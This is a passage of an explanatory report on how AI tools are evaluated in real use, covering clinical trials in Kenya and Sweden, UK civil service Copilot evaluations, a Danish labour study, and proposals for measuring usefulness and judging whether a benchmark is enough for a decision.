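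An old result can still be useful after a new version comes out. The older and newer versions of the mammogram software performed almost identically on archived images from women who later had an interval cancer. That is a reason to think the Swedish result still applies, though it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the newer version. A language model can change in many more ways, including what it detects, how long its advice is and how often it raises an alarm. The Kenyan researchers call their results a "temporal benchmark", a record of how one version performed at one time.

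### People and places change too

A repeat wouldn't be the same study even with the old model. The Kenyan researchers have published their full instructions to GPT-4o, and other teams can ask for a demonstration copy of the software for $700 plus up to $500 a month. But GPT-4o's internal parameters aren't public, so an exact repeat also depends on OpenAI continuing to sell access to the same version. In England, a hospital had to stop using one tool because its supplier went bankrupt.

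The people may also have changed. If Penda repeated its trial with the same officers and the same version of GPT-4o, the model could seem less useful than in 2025 because the officers had already learned from the model's earlier warnings. METR had a more serious version of this problem when developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Moving to a new site could also change the result. Penda is a private, urban network that already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback. AI might help more at a rural clinic with little supervision, or less at one that can't provide the tests the AI suggests. If a repeat study used a newer model at such a clinic and found a large benefit, researchers couldn't tell whether it came from the model or the clinic. They could separate the two by testing both models at both sites, but that would take four groups of patients, plus any groups without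 AI.

### What one trial can support

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a successful trial supports a "bounded claim" about one intervention, outcome and setting. The intervention includes the model, the clinicians and the way they work. If a trial finds that doctors diagnose better with an AI system, that may be because they catch its mistakes, so the result wouldn't justify letting the system work alone. Likewise, a trial showing that AI-written summaries save time wouldn't show that they preserve important medical details.

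Researchers can sometimes extend a result by adjusting for known differences between sites. In the simplest case, they estimate the effect for each type of patient and average those effects using the new site's mix:

effect at the new site = sum of (share of each type at the new site × effect on that type)

Suppose a tool prevents 10 treatment failures per 1,000 patients with fever and none among other patients. If 60% of patients in the trial had a fever, it prevented 6 failures per 1,000 overall. At a clinic where 20% of patients have a fever, the estimate would be 2 per 1,000.

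The calculation assumes that the tool helps feverish patients equally at both clinics. That could be wrong if one clinic has no laboratory, and adjusting the patient mix would not reveal the error. The method also cannot predict the effect of a new model, because no patients in the trial were treated with it.

### Better rules for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines for making trials easier to interpret and compare. One is to keep the same model version throughout the study, so that an update doesn't change what participants are using. This makes the result clearer, but the study then doesn't measure the update's effects.

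The paper also recommends a template for stating conclusions. Under it, the Kenyan trial's conclusion would be roughly that, at 16 clinics around Nairobi in 2025, access to GPT-4o advice led to an estimated 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients over 14 days, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, compared with the same record system without advice. Applying this result to another model or country would require further evidence. This wording is harder to turn into a headline, but a clinic manager could see immediately whether it describes their clinic.

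Another guideline would make trials considerably larger. It asks for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers treat a new effect as well supported. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the system had no effect. For 80% power, the number of participants is proportional to the square of the sum of two standard values, one for the threshold and one for the power:

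(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7

A trial therefore needs about 70% more participants to meet the stricter threshold. The threshold would reduce false positives in a field where people are quick to believe surprising results, but a university team that can barely afford one trial might then be unable to run any. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that AI still changes faster than trial results can be reported.

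### Shared test sites

Researchers could also save money by sharing equipment, participants and approvals. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that is building a shared test site. Sponsors pay for the tests, and large panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks. The software logs whether participants follow the AI's suggestions, correct them or give up. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same tasks, and both people and a language model score the results.

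Running scripts and people side by side can show where the scripts are misleading, much as Bean and colleagues showed with simulated patients. Companies could also test a new chatbot on an existing panel instead of each recruiting their own. But FRAME uses stand-in tasks, partly to avoid exposing participants to harm, so it is closer to a large laboratory experiment than to a deployment study. A transport company could learn how panel members handle an imaginary delivery problem, but not whether its own dispatchers would trust the AI during a snowstorm.

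Shared hospital sites could allow AI to be tested in conditions closer to ordinary work. Oxford University Hospitals describes a programme to build a common platform for evaluating clinical AI, with studies of head scans in emergency departments and automatic reports on chest X-rays. The EDITH breast cancer screening trial will test five AI systems at 30 sites, according to BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Testing five systems in separate trials takes ten groups of patients, but only six if they can all share one control group. The saving is largest when the systems do the same job and become available at about the same time.

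### Staggered roll-outs and changing models

When an organisation has already decided to give everyone an AI system, it can still randomise the order in which sites receive it. The waiting sites then serve as a control group, and no site has to go without the system permanently. The English X-ray programme staggered its rollout, but not at random. Trusts with better computer systems or more staff may have started earlier, so a simple comparison of early and late trusts would mix the effect of AI with the effect of those advantages.

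The planned expansion to every trust by 2029 would be a chance to randomise the order in which trusts start. Randomising would work only if trusts could start roughly on schedule and had collected figures beforehand, which many couldn't do last time. Once every trust has the system, there is no control group left, so a staggered roll-out suits results that appear within weeks better than cancers that take years to develop.

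To keep up with new models, a trial has to continue when a new version appears. Researchers could keep recruiting, randomly assign some participants to the new version, and compare them only with people who joined during the same period. Otherwise a bad flu season could make the new version look worse than the previous one.

It is hard to recruit enough people before the next version arrives. By the earlier estimate, a trial like the Kenyan one would need about 33,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. The actual trial recruited for 12 weeks and analysed about 9,300 patients. If a new model appeared every three months, the network would need more than three times as many patients in the same period to test each model for a fall of that size.

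A clinic could instead test a policy, such as always using the newest model that passes a fixed set of safety checks. The study would then combine results from all the versions into one estimate, which would better reflect what the clinic would be buying. A bad version could still go unnoticed in the average, as it could in Waymo's crash rate.

### How much more machines could do

Much of the difficulty of automating these studies may be temporary. Language models could increasingly phone patients, fill in approval forms and read reports. They already label sales conversations, search agents' records and grade clinical notes. In the English study, researchers coded the interviews line by line by hand, and a model could have produced a first version of that coding in minutes.

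Models could also help with interpretation by trying many reasonable ways of analysing the same data. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. A machine could easily run 50 alternative analyses, which would be tedious for a person, and readers could then see how much a result depends on the researchers' choices.

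Better records could make an even bigger difference. The Swedish trial used an existing screening programme, image archive and cancer registry. If clinics had similar systems, introducing an AI tool could become more like running an A/B test. Trials of more capable AI might also need fewer patients, because larger effects are easier to detect. If a new model halved treatment failures, a trial would need about 7,100 patients instead of 33,000.

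This is a good argument that studies will become cheaper, but it doesn't apply equally to every step. Faster interview analysis wouldn't have helped much in England in 2024, when most hospitals hadn't yet switched the tools on. A model can fill in a trust's safety form, but someone at the trust still has to decide whether to accept responsibility for the risk. Patients also have to be willing to take part and tell the truth about how they are.

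Each automated measurement also needs its own check. If an AI caller replaced the research assistants in Kenya, patients might hang up more often or be less willing to admit that they hadn't taken their medicine. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some patients a human caller. Doing this once would be worthwhile for a tool used in many trials, but researchers would have to repeat the test when the caller or the patients changed substantially.

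When outcomes take a long time to appear, even perfect automation would leave most of the delay. In the Swedish trial, instant analysis, writing and peer review would have brought the main result forward by about seven months. Researchers would still have had to follow each woman for two years to learn whether her screening had missed a cancer, and software companies would have kept releasing new versions in the meantime.

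## Why the findings do not reduce to one comparable score

A study can be hard to compare with others even if it finishes before its AI system is out of date. In late 2024, thousands of British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In one official evaluation, staff reported saving 26 minutes a day. In another, the evaluators found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive. These results are compatible because the first concerns reported time savings and the second concerns productivity, and neither is a general score for Copilot.

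### Three evaluations of one office assistant

The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The service gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations and surveyed them near the end of the three-month trial. The 7,115 people who replied chose a time band, from less than five minutes saved per day to more than an hour. The service averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes. The service did not time any work or use a control group, though a minister told UK Parliament (2025) that the trial had used "a robust methodology".

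The people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than average. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't reply saved half as much time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they guessed it would have taken without it. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This adjustment made a big difference for some tasks.

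| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The department didn't publish a daily total, but its figures allow a rough one. Multiplying the adjusted saving for each task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives about 610 hours, or 24 minutes per person per working day. That is almost the same as the cross-government figure. Without the adjustment, the daily total per person would be more than 55 minutes.

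Staff in the two evaluations therefore thought they saved similar amounts of time. The department's negative finding was about whether the saved time led to higher productivity. Six colleagues without Copilot said they hadn't noticed any improvement, but the department acknowledged that productivity wasn't a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. The lack of evidence that Copilot raises productivity is therefore only very weak evidence that it doesn't.

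The adjustment is also open to question because it treats an hour spent on a new task as an hour lost, which makes sense only if the work was worthless. METR made roughly the opposite choice in its analysis of coding transcripts, counting such tasks as large savings.

The department also timed six people with Copilot and five without it on short tasks. Those with Copilot made slides in about 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5. The samples are too small to conclude much about Copilot, but the example shows how speed can improve while quality falls. Results were also mixed in the Kenyan clinic trial, where notes improved but patients' recovery did not clearly improve.

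A third evaluation produced a figure that is not comparable with the others. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), economists compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is the average saving per task across eight tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Adding up the eight estimates gives 155 minutes, about a third of a working day. A saving that large is hard to believe, so the users and non-users may have differed in ways the analysis missed.

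### Time savings that didn't affect Danish pay

Surveys of time saved don't show what happens to that time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) looked for effects in Danish records of pay and working hours. It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, about their use of AI chatbots, then compared how users' and non-users' earnings had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

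Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users without it, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for that earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years later, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

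The 2% limit is an update from an earlier version of the paper. That version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported an average time saving of 3% and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Either version would have detected a 3% rise in pay, equal to the full time saving, but the updated analysis could have missed a 1.5% rise, equal to half of it.

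Workers can save time without earning more or working fewer hours. Most users (85%) said they had spent the saved time on other tasks, which wouldn't change their recorded hours. Some of the work was new, such as teachers checking for homework written by AI. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have overestimated them, as the developers did in METR's first trial. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether firms were producing more because they had company accounts only up to 2022.

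Chatbot users did change occupations more often. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few switched to raise average earnings. A score based only on average pay would not show this change.

### How comparison groups and workplaces change the answer

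The answer can also depend on whom researchers compare with the users. The Department for Work and Pensions first estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 10 minutes per task. The estimate rose to 19 minutes when the department adjusted for people's interest in AI. The department suggests that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides some of the benefit. But it measured interest only after users had had Copilot for months, and using Copilot could have made them more interested.

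*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared whole occupations by how much of their work language models could affect, and found that earnings rose in the most exposed occupations. A comparison between users and non-users could miss such an effect. If chatbots raised pay equally for all accountants, comparing accountants who used chatbots with those who didn't would show no difference.

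That probably didn't happen in Denmark, where the 11 occupations' share of total earnings stayed at about 20%. Comparing occupations has its own weakness, because other economic changes may have affected accountants and builders differently in the same years.

The same product can also have different effects in different workplaces. In Denmark, 7% of workers used chatbots daily if their employer did nothing to support it, compared with 28% if the employer encouraged chatbots, provided one and offered training. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment in which companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen workers, and uptake depended heavily on the company. An estimate of time saved per licence therefore depends partly on the employer.

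### How many hours is an error worth?

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and tested two tools on the same tasks, with the same staff and a good control group. For every 1,000 tasks, tool A saves 200 hours and makes 6 serious errors, while tool B saves 120 hours and makes 2. To rank them, someone has to decide how many hours of saved time an error cancels out. If that number is c, the net benefits are:

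A = 200 − 6c

B = 120 − 2c

The two are equal when 80 = 4c, so A ranks first only if an error costs less than 20 hours.

| Cost of one serious error | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 170 hours | 110 hours |
| 20 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| 40 hours | −40 hours | 40 hours |
| 70 hours | −220 hours | −20 hours |

A team using the tool for internal meeting notes might reasonably choose A, because someone can correct a wrong note in minutes. An office that decides benefit claims might choose B or neither, because an error could leave a family without money for weeks, and the family gains nothing from the time the staff save.

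If researchers had tested each tool on only 1,000 tasks, the difference between 6 errors and 2 could easily be luck. Two equally reliable tools would split eight errors at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. Testing on more tasks would give better estimates of the error rates, but it wouldn't show how much weight to give each error.

Sometimes the weights don't matter. If B saved 210 hours and still made only 2 errors, it would beat A whatever an error cost.

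### Usefulness as a list of changes

Ishani Mondal and Shweta Bhardwaj of the University of Maryland propose keeping the separate results and adding them up only when someone has to make a choice. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, they define a system's usefulness as a change in what a person can do:

usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before or without it

Ability here is a list of measures, such as speed, accuracy and how much the person remembers later. The result is therefore a list of changes, for one kind of user with one goal in one setting at one time. A buyer can turn the list into a score by giving each change a weight:

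score = w₁ × change₁ + w₂ × change₂ + …

Mondal and Bhardwaj use the sum only for reporting, because a total can hide serious harm to one group. The calculation for tools A and B is a simple case of this sum, with a weight of 1 for each hour saved and −c for each error.

What a study measures depends on its baseline. Comparing essays a student writes with and without AI on the same day measures how much the AI helps. Comparing the student's unaided essays before and after a term of using AI measures something closer to learning, and a student could do better on the first measure and worse on the second. But the student would also have learned other things that term, so researchers would need a control group.

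Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the method with an imaginary coding assistant that scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security reviewers. At a company where these groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the staff, the average is +0.10. If the shares of senior and junior engineers were reversed, the average would be −0.11. Both averages assume that a point means the same for every group, but the method lets each group have its own weights.

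Reporting results separately also requires many more participants. Five kinds of user, three goals and two settings make 30 combinations. With 100 people using the system and 100 going without it in each combination, a study would need 6,000 people, and it could reliably detect only large differences within each one.

Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest checking simulated users against real ones, then using them to reduce the cost. In their example, a simulated junior engineer's unaided skill falls by 23%. A language model doesn't lose programming skill by relying on an assistant, so this prediction would depend heavily on researchers' assumptions about people.

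### What the 28 cases show

To support their proposal, Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark but fell short in some other way. Nine each are from education and healthcare, six from software and four from law. They identify three common problems: the benchmark measures the wrong thing, it covers only the short term, or its average hides a group that does badly.

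One healthcare case shows two of these problems. An algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which its designers used as a proxy for illness. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically enrolled, instead of 17.7%. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have fixed this, because cost was the wrong target.

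Many of the other cases are weaker evidence about generative AI in actual use. Nearly half concern other kinds of system, including hospital alarms, an essay-marking program and software that predicts reoffending. Several are laboratory tests, such as one in which about 40% of the code written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a security weakness. Others rely partly on inference. The case about AI-written study notes, for example, draws on older research showing that people remember more when they recall information themselves.

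The accounts of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection, are also inconsistent. According to the main text, the model misses 67% of sepsis cases, but according to the table of cases, outside researchers found high or reasonable performance.

The collection shows that benchmarks can mislead in many fields and in several ways, but it can't show how often they do. All 28 cases are failures, so there are no successes to compare them with. If Mondal and Bhardwaj had tracked 100 systems with high benchmark scores after deployment, they could have counted how many were useful.

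### When a single score is reasonable

A long list of results is not much help to a hospital that can afford only one system, or to a regulator that has to approve or reject one. They will rank systems somehow, and if they give each result an explicit weight, other people can at least see and challenge the ranking. Otherwise, they may rank systems by whichever number is easiest to find, such as minutes saved.

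Medicine has a common unit for comparing the benefits of different treatments. Health economists multiply the years of life a treatment adds by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. Two extra years at 0.5 count the same as one year in full health. A health service can then compare how much a cancer drug and a hip operation cost for the same gain. People dispute the weights, but at least the weights are explicit. No similar unit is widely accepted for comparing an hour of a civil servant's time with a wrong benefits decision.

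A single ranking is much easier to defend within one deployment. In the trial on 100 websites, the sales agents worked in the same shops with the same kind of visitors, so their sales figures would be comparable, and the shops clearly cared about revenue. A buyer could still reject the agent with higher sales if it made too many false claims.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) recommends a similar approach for teams that want to run models on their own computers. A team would write test tasks based on its own data, run each model several times, and compare the models' speed, memory use, reliability and types of failure as well as the share of tasks each passed. The results would be one input to the decision, alongside human review and monitoring.

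### Combining results from different sites

Medical researchers also combine trials of the same treatment in a meta-analysis, which is usually an average that gives more weight to more precise results. In the simplest version, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The trials must measure the same outcome against similar comparison groups. They must also have different participants, or the analysis will count some people twice.

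The British Copilot evaluations do not meet these conditions. The Government Digital Service estimated a daily total, while the Department for Work and Pensions estimated an average per task. That department and the Department for Business and Trade also took part in the cross-government trial, so the evaluations probably include some of the same people.

Even when the outcome measures match, an average can hide large differences between sites. Suppose a tool saves 30 minutes a day at one office and 10 at another, each with a standard error of 5 minutes. Simple pooling gives an average of 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27. That interval contains neither office's estimate, because this method assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere.

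A better method allows the effect to vary between offices. Suppose the true average saving is 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes between offices. With the same precision as before, a study of 25 offices would estimate the average to within about 4 minutes, and a study of 100 offices to within about 2. But the saving at the next office could still be anywhere from about 0 to 40 minutes, because studying more offices doesn't reduce the differences between them.

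A government buying licences for every office may care mostly about the average, but the manager of one office needs to know where that office is likely to fall in the range. Researchers can help by finding out what explains the variation, such as training or the type of work, but to do that they need many sites to have recorded these factors in the same way.

### Whether a benchmark settles a decision

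A buyer may not need a complete measure of usefulness if the available evidence is enough for the decision at hand. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a way to check this. Researchers put all the options with the same benchmark result into a group. If the right decision is the same for everything in each group, the benchmark is sufficient. In symbols, the decision D has to be a function of the evidence E:

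D = φ(E)

If two cases have the same result but call for different decisions, analysing that result further can't show which decision each case needs. Suppose two departments both report saving 26 minutes a day, but only one produces more work. If renewing the licences depends on output, a manager can't decide from the time saved alone.

Mansouri and Arai first tested the idea on artificial data. They built prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a different quantity that mattered in deployment. In another test, when the two quantities differed most, even perfect knowledge of the benchmark quantity was enough to decide on just 45.4% of candidates.

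The experiment shows that a model can be accurate and well calibrated on a benchmark but unreliable for a related decision. Its figures don't estimate how often ordinary benchmarks fail, because Mansouri and Arai designed the data so that the benchmark missed much of what mattered. The result would have been better if they had made the two quantities more alike.

They also used real data on chemicals and materials. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests, they used seven tests as the benchmark and tried to predict the result of an eighth, which detects a cell's response to damage. They grouped compounds that had the same seven results and reported that 97.9% of the groups were mixed, meaning that compounds in the group differed on the eighth test. But a single exception makes a group mixed, and predicting the majority result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds.

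The problem was larger in JARVIS, a public collection of data on materials. The benchmark was a prediction of the energy involved in forming a material, but the decision depended on the material's band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity. Decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong for 20.3% of the materials. When Mansouri and Arai decided only the clear cases and measured the band gap for the rest, errors fell to 0.128%.

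Most of that improvement came from taking the missing measurement. The benchmark settled only 2.46% of the JARVIS cases, so the method required measuring the other 97.5%. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, measuring pays off in JARVIS as long as each measurement costs less than about £207. For the toxicity data, where the benchmark was already right nearly 99% of the time, the limit is about £12.

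The extra measurement doesn't always need to cover so many cases. In another JARVIS test, a different, well-chosen measurement settled 72.0% of cases and led to wrong decisions in 0.54% of all cases. A measurement chosen for its similarity to the benchmark settled only 15.1% and led to more errors.

None of these tests involved people using an AI system. A laboratory can run another toxicity test on a compound whenever it needs to. For an AI office assistant, the missing measurement might be how much useful work staff produce over several months, and getting it would require another deployment study.
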